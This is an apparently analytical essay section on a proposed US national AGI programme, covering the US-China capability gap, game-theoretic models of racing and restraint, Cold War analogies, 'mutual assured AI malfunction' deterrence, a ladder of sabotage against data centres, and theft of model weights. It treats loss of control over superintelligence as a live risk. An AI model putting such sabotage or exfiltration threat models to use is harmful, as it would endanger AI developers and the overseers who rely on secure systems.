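No public measure shows how far ahead of China the United States is in developing AGI. The nearest substitute compares closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. American companies make the leading closed models, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, and its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), noted that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Interconnects, an AI research newsletter, used the same index to put the gap at roughly three to seven months since January 2025, when the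 Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1.

The lag depends on the task. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled furniture.

The gap may be wider than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen, and found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. That would make Epoch AI's four months nearly eight. But hosting could explain some of the difference, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower scores. Interconnects also objected that standard tests give models a very simple set of tools instead of the coding software that developers train them to use.

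These estimates are only a rough guide to the lead a mission would have. Chinese companies may have better models than they have released, and American companies certainly do. A country four months behind on today's tests could also fall much further behind if it lacked the chips for the next generation of models.

If the American lead is four to eight months, it is far short of Aschenbrenner's two years. The six-month pause he suggested could put the United States two months behind if its lead were only four months. Pooling American computing power might add six or seven months, making the lead 10 to 15 months if China did not respond.

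China might also speed up without a crash programme. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. If Chinese companies keep pace partly through distillation, faster American progress would help them for as long as the mission sold access to its models. The mission could stop selling access, but then it would lose revenue and the public couldn't use the models.

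### Whether a leader would spend its lead

American officials have given little sign that they would use a lead to slow down. Financial Express quoted Jay Clayton as warning that "the risk of not being first is high". An official who holds this view could still support a pause once first place is secure, but he will want to be very sure of first place before he gives up any of the lead.

Some of the companies have been more willing to slow down. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) proposed putting outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace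 of AI development* (2026). Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, according to press reports that Rendall and colleagues cite, and declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The companies were not unanimous. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who had written in August of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Of these two aims, only slowing rivals would add time for safety work.

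Calling for a slowdown is easy, and the pauses the companies took in 2026 lasted weeks. An advocate of a mission could fairly reply that companies would pause only briefly if they wanted to slow down but feared each other, and that a merger would free them to slow down. But the merger would also move the decision from executives who say they want to slow down to a government that has so far said it doesn't. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner's plan for assuming that the United States would make a safety regime an important goal. A later administration might make it one.

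The way a mission wins its funding could limit its director's choices later. Forethought warned that a government that created a mission to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. Members of Congress who had voted to fund the mission so that the country would win would want to know why it had stopped advancing.

Aschenbrenner gave an example of how hard it could be to decide whether to delay. Some alignment measurements look ambiguous, and the director wonders whether to postpone the next training run by three months. Then intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and started its own intelligence explosion. The director would probably go ahead, with such an alarming report and only unclear evidence of danger. Aschenbrenner was not confident that a government project would make such choices well, though he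 thought start-ups would do worse.

The Manhattan Project faced an easier version of this choice and did not slow down. In November 1944 Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the project because he feared a German bomb, left Los Alamos the next month. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work went on at full speed. The war with Japan gave them a reason to continue, so this does not prove that a project with a lead never uses it to slow down. But the project kept hurrying after its original reason for doing so, the fear of a German bomb, was gone.

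A more valuable lead is also harder to give up. Aschenbrenner thought that in a fast intelligence explosion a lead of only months could be decisive. If six months are enough for a decisive military advantage, a country with an eight-month lead can spare only two months for safety, while a country with a two-year lead can spare 18. His plan therefore needs a lead much longer than any recent estimate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), doubted that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, a leader could safely let China catch up, but it would also have had much less reason to hurry.

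### Whether faster AGI could steady relations between states

Speed might have a benefit even without a pause. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argued that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. States then know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are or what those rivals intend. Each may assume the worst, and one may strike before it falls behind. Getting through this period faster would leave less time for such mistakes.

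Kreps also expected AGI itself to help. A government could use it to simulate a crisis before acting, for instance to estimate the economic blowback from sanctions, the domestic effects of a blockade, or the chance that a conflict would escalate through proxies. She imagined many separate systems, built by governments and companies, that used common methods for testing and reporting their forecasts. If two rivals' systems predicted similar consequences, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

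Kreps's argument gives only limited support to a national mission, because it depends on openness as well as speed. She assumed that governments could follow one another's progress through published test results, the size of training runs and similar signs. She wanted states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, not as a "secret weapon" for whoever gets it first. She also acknowledged that a state could put itself at a disadvantage if it disclosed its progress while its rival did not.

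Kreps's timescale also matters, because she assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. A mission that saved ten months would shorten a 15-year wait by about 6%, which would hardly change the chance of a crisis. If AGI were two years away, saving ten months would shorten the wait by about 42%, but states would also have much less time to agree on what to disclose.

Kreps's main historical example suggests that the uncertainty may not end when the technology arrives. She pointed to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other. But the United States had the atomic bomb from 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Neither side could tell, just from having the bomb, how many the other had or when it would use them. A rival's progress on AGI could be even harder to judge, because other countries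 could not easily tell whether an intelligence explosion had begun or how far it had gone.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, took the opposite view in the same collection. He argued that the speed of the competition was itself the danger, because companies and countries would cut corners on safety and security to get ahead. The collection's editors thought the disagreement would probably depend on whether he was right about the pressure to cut corners, and on whether that pressure also made openness less likely. A mission modelled on the Manhattan Project would probably be fast and secret, so China would know the programme existed but have to guess how far it had got.

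## Whether a mission would start a race with China

A mission would lengthen the American lead much less if China sped up in response. In the earlier example, the lead would grow to eight months instead of 14. Advocates of a mission usually assume that China is already racing to AGI, so an American programme would do little to change China's plans. Critics think that China has other goals and that a mission would make it start racing. China might also begin a crash programme once AGI looks close, whatever the United States does. In that case, a mission would make the race start earlier but would not be its only cause.

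### What China is aiming for

Official Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI than on reaching AGI, and a country can win a race to use AI with models a few months behind the best. The "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet published in August 2025 sets adoption targets for new AI devices and agents of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* (2025) pointed out that American enthusiasts expected AGI within a couple of years, while China was focusing on practical uses, as it had when it took the lead in e-commerce and electronic payments.

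In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasted China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. The Wire China, which published the article, also described an April 2025 law that promised private firms stronger rights and signalled looser state control. That would be an odd step for a government about to put its AI companies under central command. In a later chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

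In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues, who quote that chapter, thought it was far from clear that China was racing. They drew partly on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology that examined the question in April 2025. They saw neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also noted that American technology companies do much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat and stand to gain from it. The companies' interest is a reason to check their claims, though it doesn't make the claims false.

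Chinese companies also give away the weights of many of their strongest models. A government convinced that AGI would bring a decisive military advantage would be unlikely to allow that for long. But giving models away helps a country that is behind win users, and these models reveal little about what the companies have not released.

Other evidence suggests that China may be racing. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. Two years later President Xi Jinping told the Politburo to use the "whole-nation system", China's method of mobilising the state behind a technical goal, to become self-reliant in AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid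 visiting the United States, the kind of precaution a racing state would take.

Some Chinese companies openly want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said so in 2024. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reported in October 2025 that the head of Alibaba had presented a plan for reaching superintelligence, and treated it as a shift in China's approach. Alibaba's share price rose to historic levels, so its executives had a commercial reason to talk this way. A participant in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* thought that people in both countries saw a race, but that Americans more often used the idea to advance other aims, while it was "more baked into the dynamic in China".

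China spends heavily on AI, but far less than the United States does. Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that capital spending on AI in China would reach $84–98 billion that year, more than half of it from the government. The top of that range is about 0.5% of Chinese GDP, slightly above the Manhattan Project's peak share of the American economy. But many companies and local governments spent the money on many different things. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft began 2026 planning to spend more than six times Bank of America's estimate for China.

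A shortage of chips may also be holding China back. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. It might therefore be hard to tell from China's actions whether its leaders want to race.

Trump described a decisive race in his Genesis Mission order, but almost a year later Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. Talk of a race may therefore not be enough to start one, but a mission would be a more convincing signal because it would commit money and chips.

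On balance, the public evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI and that the Chinese state has not made it a national goal. This is similar to the position of the United States before any mission. The evidence is weaker on secret plans, since a state that began a crash programme would probably try to hide it.

### When both countries would race anyway

If the competition is a prisoner's dilemma, China will race with or without a mission once its leaders understand their position. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when AGI would put two countries in that position.

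In their model, each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives *A*. The other receives *B*, the smaller benefit of adopting AGI built by the winner. If both choose the same pace, they have an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

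A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't therefore gains, before counting the cost,

*g* = (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

If *g* is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, restraint is stable as long as each country expects it of the other. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. Then *g* is 1.6, and the table shows what the United States can expect at two values of *c*.

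| United States | China | US payoff if *c* = 1 | US payoff if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 3 |

With a cost of 1, the United States does better by accelerating whatever China does. With a cost of 3, it does better by keeping to the baseline pace if it expects China to do the same, but by accelerating if it expects China to accelerate. The baseline pace is the better choice if the United States thinks the chance that China will keep to it is above *g*/*c*, which is 53% when the cost is 3.

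In every version of the model that Abraham and colleagues analysed, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. That result depends on the assumption that both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one accelerates, so a second racer adds no danger. Two hurried programmes may well be more dangerous than one. If the second added more than 1.6 to the harm, in the model's units, China would do better to keep to the baseline pace even if the United States raced.

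Abraham and colleagues also considered a game with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and each country earns ordinary returns from AI until it does. Suppose racing is worth 0.6 more than restraint if AGI arrives, as in the example with a cost of 1, but restraint earns 0.2 more in each round without AGI. If each country commits to one pace for the whole game, restraint is stable only while the chance of AGI in each round is below 25%. A mission that brought AGI closer could therefore make restraint harder to sustain, even if nobody changed their mind about the risks.

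### When restraint depends on trust

Katzke and Futerman argue that the US and China face a trust dilemma over superintelligence, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and races only if it expects the other to race. They reason that building superintelligence would endanger the builder too, through war, loss of control or the end of its own political system. Restraint in their model means not building superintelligence at all, whereas in Abraham and colleagues' model it means building AGI more slowly. The table gives the American payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's example, and China's are the same with the roles reversed.

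| | China is restrained | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States is restrained | 10 | 0 |
| United States races | 2 | 1 |

The table in their paper gives these payoffs only if the column player's number comes first in each cell. If the row player's number came first, as is usual, restraint would be better whatever the other side did, and there would be no dilemma.

Let *t* be the chance that China holds back. The expected value for the United States is then 10*t* if it holds back and 2*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 + *t*, if it races. Holding back is better if *t* is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race, as long as it puts the chance of the rival holding back above that threshold.

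The threshold is low largely because a restrained state whose rival races gets 0, only slightly worse than the 1 each state gets when both race. If it got −7 instead, restraint would require a 50% chance that the rival was also restrained. Katzke and Futerman can defend the small difference by arguing that a mutual race would probably end in disaster anyway. But an official who trusts his own engineers to avoid disaster will think letting China win is much worse than racing it.

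The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) calculates how high the risk of losing control must be for restraint to be stable. If neither side builds superintelligence, each gets 0. If one side builds it, that side either wins or loses control, and losing control is equally disastrous for both. Restraint is stable if the chance of losing control is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss in a disaster. The risk must therefore exceed 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 50% if the two are equal in size.

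That formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to China, because it compares building with holding back when China isn't building. But the worse a state thinks losing would be, the more confident it must be that its rival will hold back. Suppose *W* is 1, *D* is 9, the risk of losing control is 20%, and each side has an even chance of winning a race. If defeat by China is worth −1, the United States should hold back when it thinks China is more than 44% likely to do the same. If defeat is as bad as a disaster, the threshold rises to 80%. Advocates who describe a Chinese victory as the end of freedom therefore make restraint harder to justify, even if they accept that neither side would build if the other held back.

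*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) used a different model and also found that accumulating risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

### Why a frightened state would still build

Katzke and Futerman admit that a state might build superintelligence despite the danger. In their example, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It expects that China building it would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, which American leaders consider equally bad. They therefore choose to build, since they prefer a 10% chance of the worst outcome to a 20% chance.

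The choice changes if racing makes the technology more dangerous. If hurrying raised the chance of losing control from 10% to 25%, the United States would do better not to build. It would also do better not to build if an agreement with inspections cut the chance of China building from 20% to 5%, even if the risk from an American project stayed at 10%. A risk of war could also change the choice. If building carried a 12% chance of provoking an equally catastrophic war, in addition to the 10% chance of losing control, the total risk would be about 21%.

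These figures are officials' subjective estimates, which can be wrong. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a warning about relying on trust. President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and both superpowers signed a treaty banning them in 1972. Although the United States had shown real restraint, Soviet officials assumed that the Americans would cheat, and partly for that reason they built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

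### What a mission would change in Beijing

Chinese leaders already know that American companies want to build superintelligence. If they expect those companies to succeed, a mission would raise their estimate of the danger only a little, which supports the advocates' view. But a mission might still change what they think coming second would mean for China.

At present, a country that comes second can buy access to American models, train its own models on their answers, or wait for others to copy the methods. A secret government project would prevent much of this, and its stated purpose would be to get ahead of China. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, a mission would lower *B*, the value of coming second. Suppose first place is worth 10, *B* is now 6, *x* is 0.3 and the cost is 1. Then *g* is 0.8, and restraint is stable if trust is high enough. If a mission lowered *B* to 2, *g* would rise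 to 1.6, and racing would be China's better choice whatever the United States did.

A mission could also persuade Chinese leaders that AGI matters more than they had thought, because American officials with access to the companies' best models would have decided it was worth a national programme. Katzke and Futerman point out that if rivals have not noticed the importance of superintelligence, the United States has no race to win. A mission might then create the competitor it was supposed to beat. An advocate can answer that China will notice eventually and that the United States should use the time before then. But this is a reason to move quietly, which a programme that needs public money and new power plants could hardly do.

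If the United States gained months by merging its AI companies, China could do the same. The Chinese government has more power over its companies than the American government has over its own, so it might finish its merger sooner.

Jim Mitre, who directs work on global risks at RAND, said in May 2025 that a Manhattan-style effort made sense if the only goal was to keep the American lead, but that it might spur China to race and make the world less stable. He also warned that a moratorium could let China or another country pull ahead. The first warning assumes that China is not yet fully racing, and the second assumes that China would not stop if the United States did. Both assumptions could be true if Chinese leaders respond more strongly to a Manhattan-style effort than to an American moratorium.

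### The race against a German bomb

The United States has twice begun a crash programme because it wrongly believed that an enemy was ahead. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and refugee physicists feared that Hitler would get the first bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt of the danger and asking him to support uranium research. Roosevelt approved a programme to develop a bomb in October 1941.

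Germany soon chose not to race. According to the historian Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), the German army concluded in the winter of 1941–42 that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take years. Germany was short of labour and materials, and its scientists continued only small-scale work on reactors. The US Army was then just taking over the American programme.

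The Allies did not know this at the time. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb. General Groves wrote in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), that he had to assume a full German effort until he had positive knowledge to the contrary. The Strasbourg papers supplied much of the proof in November 1944, after the Manhattan Project had built enormous plants. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that some of his colleagues stayed to see whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would save American lives in the Pacific or feared for their careers.

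The physicists' original fear was reasonable, given Germany's scientists and the consequences of a Nazi bomb. Einstein later called signing the letter a great mistake, but he thought the danger from Germany partly excused it. The fear became harder to defend as evidence about Germany's bomb effort improved.

The programme also helped to start a race with the Soviet Union. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in early 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission. He guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The Soviet Union began a small one, helped by reports from its spies. Stalin made it a top priority within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima.

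### The missile gap

The second mistake began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States and then launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November an official panel, the Gaither committee, warned President Dwight Eisenhower that American bombers could soon be vulnerable to a surprise missile attack. Some intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

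Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, worked 70-hour weeks trying to prevent the expected attack. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalled that he and a colleague did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. In 1961 he learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, all at one site. Khrushchev had been bluffing. He had also passed up the years in which a crash programme might have given him a real advantage, so Ellsberg came to doubt that the Soviet Union was seeking world conquest.

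American officials had begun to suspect the truth earlier, as spy planes and then satellites found few Soviet missiles. John F. Kennedy still campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and Christopher Preble's *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) shows how useful the issue was to him. Less than three weeks after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap. The United States went on to deploy more than a thousand long-range missiles by 1967. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam reported that McNamara had defended a force of about that size as the smallest that Congress would accept. After the Soviet Union began its own large build-up in the mid-1960s, the two countries were in a real arms race.

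Both programmes continued after the evidence no longer supported them, because by then they had budgets, supporters and new purposes. A mission to build AGI might be just as hard to cancel if officials learned that China was not racing. Officials could also underestimate China's progress, as the CIA did with the Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

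A government could try to guard against both mistakes by preparing a mission and launching it only if China started one. It could secure sites and draft contracts, then watch whether Chinese companies stopped releasing their models, leading researchers stopped publishing, or chips moved to a single project. Katzke and Futerman describe a similar approach, promising to cooperate if the other side does, as a way to sustain restraint. They doubt that any promise alone could bind a state that thought its survival was at stake, so each government would need to see what the other was doing. The United States would also lose some of its lead while waiting for evidence if China began in secret. With a lead of four to eight months, the United States would need its intelligence agencies to notice a Chinese programme within weeks.

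## Attack, sabotage and theft by rival states

If China fell behind in a race to superintelligence, it could steal the American model, sabotage the computers training it or, at the extreme, bomb them. A national mission could give China more reason to do these things, but it could also protect American models better than companies do.

### The choice between theft and attack

Katzke and Futerman begin with a claim that advocates of a race usually make themselves: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat any other state despite its nuclear deterrent. A gradual rise in capability would not give this advantage, because rivals could keep pace or interfere in time. The argument therefore applies to a mission that leads quickly to superintelligence, and might not apply if AGI spread slowly through the economy.

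China's nuclear weapons protect it even though it might lose an all-out war with the United States, because the United States won't risk losing a city to win. An American superintelligence that could disable those weapons would end that protection. Chinese leaders who expected this would see the project as a threat to their state's survival. They would also have to act before the project succeeded, because they could not deter the United States afterwards.

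If Chinese spies can steal the model, China keeps pace and the American lead disappears. If they can't, China faces lasting inferiority and has a reason to attack. Better security against theft would therefore increase the risk of war. Katzke and Futerman don't expect China to start by destroying American cities, which would invite destruction in return. They think it might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres, hoping the war would stay limited.

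American advocates have given China grounds for this fear. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Three possible ways out

Katzke and Futerman think the United States could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if China had not grasped its importance, if the project's progress stayed secret, or if China thought it had a good chance of winning.

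They dismiss the case in which China is unaware of the mission, because the United States would then have nobody to race. A publicly funded mission would probably alert China anyway. But Rendall and colleagues expect officials without direct evidence of superintelligence to treat it as science fiction, which would make a preventive attack less likely.

The project looks hard to keep secret because China could watch its electricity use, construction, suppliers and staff. But these signs would reveal the project's size better than its progress, and if China misjudged how close it was to succeeding, it could attack years too early.

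If China thought it could win, it would have less reason to attack. But Katzke and Futerman point out that the race would then be very close, with both countries putting nearly everything into capabilities and leaving no time for safety. This complicates the argument that a lead would allow caution, because an eight-month lead might make room for a six-month pause but might also convince China that it could no longer win, giving it more reason to attack.

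Their list leaves out the possibility that China expects to lose but doesn't attack, because it doubts that an attack would work or fears the American response. Critics of the idea that rivals would sabotage each other have focused on this possibility.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that the threat of attack might also keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it assumed that rivals would not try to stop it. China would have a reason to stop the project whether or not it trusted American engineers to keep control, because a controlled superintelligence could let the United States dominate China, and an uncontrolled one might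 kill Chinese and Americans alike.

Hendrycks and colleagues described a stand-off in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any project that seems likely to give it dominance, so none sees much point in starting one. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought the major AI powers were already in this position, since AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

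A state would have several ways to respond, which form a ladder from mild to severe:

1. It spies on the project to learn how far it has got.
2. It sabotages the project covertly, for example by having an insider or hacker spoil a training run.
3. It openly attacks the data centre's computers or power supply by cyber means.
4. It strikes data centres with missiles, drones or other weapons.
5. It attacks other targets or threatens wider war.

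Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* includes energy infrastructure among the targets of physical strikes. Starting with the mildest measures lets the attacker find out whether they are enough and gives the other side a chance to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to discuss these measures in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

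Under MAIM, a state mainly threatens to make a rival's project fail, whereas under nuclear deterrence it threatens to punish an attacker. The MAIM threat therefore depends on whether sabotage works.

### When an attack would make sense

A simple calculation shows what Chinese leaders would have to believe before they attacked. Let *p* be their estimate of the chance that the American project, if left alone, would ruin China through domination or loss of control. Let *s* be the chance that an attack would stop the project, and *w* the chance that it would lead to a catastrophic war. If war and a successful American project would be equally disastrous for China, an attack reduces the total risk when

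*p* > *w* / (*s* + *w* − *s* × *w*)

The table gives the lowest *p* at which China should attack.

| Chance of catastrophic war | Attack works 10% of the time | 50% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 53% | 18% | 11% |
| 30% | 81% | 46% | 32% |

Covert sabotage with a 1% risk of war and a 50% chance of success would make sense for China once it thought the project was more than 2% likely to ruin the country. For a missile strike with a 30% risk of war, that likelihood would have to exceed 32%, even if the strike almost always worked. China would therefore probably turn to sabotage much sooner than to open attack. The danger is that sabotage would fail and China would then have to choose between a strike and giving up.

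Sabotage may well have a low chance of success. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, noted that a developer could rebuild a damaged data centre, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put the computers underground. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute added in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers watch training closely and can return to a saved copy if someone spoils a run. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis expected sabotage to delay a project without stopping it, and thought that delay alone was unlikely to deter a state that hoped for world dominance. The attacker would then have to threaten targets other than AI projects, which is more likely to lead to war.

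But delay can matter a great deal if the lead is short. The consultancy Gladstone AI took former special forces operators to an American data centre for its report *America's Superintelligence Project*. The operators described a $20,000–30,000 attack that could disable a $2 billion site, and the data centre's head of security thought repairs would take six months to a year. A mission that was eight months ahead and trained its models there could lose most or all of its lead. The claim is hard to check because the published version names none of these people and leaves out how the attack would work. The report adds that simple, cheap additions to the building would stop some versions of the attack.

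A rival state would also have trouble knowing when to attack. Hendrycks has suggested that states treat thousands of AIs doing fully automated research as a red line. He expected that stage to last for months and to be visible to rivals. MIRI objected that the stage might pass too quickly for anyone to respond, and that automation increases gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. For example, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research in August 2026, but nobody has said what percentage would cross the line. A foreign government would also have to estimate the percentage from spies' reports.

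The threat of sabotage is meant to make rivals accept inspections, but a state might need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To avoid this circularity, MIRI suggested setting the threshold earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily, but the rule would also delay useful AI and prohibit most forms of a national mission. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, defended the original approach and argued that capable states would probably threaten sabotage in any case.

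### Why nuclear powers might hold back

Fear of retaliation could deter China from sabotage even if it thought the sabotage would work. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the uncertain danger of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Training a model is also a normal commercial activity today, so China would have to persuade other countries, and perhaps its own officials, that such training justified an attack.

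Rendall and colleagues found it hard to imagine either country starting a war over such apparently harmless activity by another nuclear power. They cited a 2025 working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND on preventive attack.

American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first atomic test, but in September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its bomb the next month. Retaliation was much less of a danger then than it would be now, because the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. But Chinese leaders might expect American superintelligence to leave them defenceless, which American leaders did not expect of a Chinese bomb.

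States have also accepted a serious risk of nuclear war to prevent a shift in power. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to force the Soviet Union to remove its missiles. They thought a preventive attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Secret cyberattacks could increase the risk of war, because a government might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems, and both sides might then expect to win.

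Sabotage might not work, and nuclear powers might not risk it. Both doubts weaken the case against a mission, because they suggest an attack is less likely without reducing what the United States would gain by winning. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy that a mission could adopt: strengthen its sites, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than relying on mutual sabotage without agreed red lines.

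The same doubts weaken MAIM as an alternative to a mission. If China can't stop a reckless American project by sabotage, it has more reason to steal the model or start a crash programme of its own. The United States also couldn't rely on sabotage to stop a reckless Chinese project.

### Whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent

China's estimate of *p* depends largely on whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that it might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence almost perfect. The political scientist James Fearon was more sceptical in his chapter of a 2025 RAND collection. As Rendall and colleagues summarise it, he argued that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures.

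Missile defence shows why a decisive advantage would be hard to get. A system that stopped 99% of 300 warheads would still let through three, which could destroy three cities. The attacker would also have to be confident that the system would work the first time, against an enemy that had prepared for it.

An earlier American attempt to overcome a nuclear deterrent did not provoke an attack. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union responded by studying countermeasures and trying to limit the programme through negotiation. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev refused deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan confined the work to the laboratory. But the defences were many years from working, so Soviet leaders could wait, whereas Chinese leaders might think they had only months.

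Nobody can rule out that superintelligence would find a method no one has imagined. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Wildeford and Delaney give two further reasons to doubt a decisive advantage, even if such a method exists. Capabilities may not rise suddenly, and theft may keep the second country close behind.

Fearon's argument weakens the case for a mission more than the case against one. If superintelligence can't overcome nuclear weapons, the United States could survive coming second, and the main military reason for a crash programme disappears. The risk of attack also falls, but only if Chinese leaders agree with Fearon. If they wrongly believe that the mission threatens their deterrent, the United States would risk war for an advantage it couldn't gain.

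### Stealing the weights

China would probably try theft before sabotage, because theft is less likely to start a war and gives it a model as well as information. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. A model with a trillion two-byte weights is a two-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. At one megabyte a second, copying the file out would take 23 days, which gives guards more time to notice.

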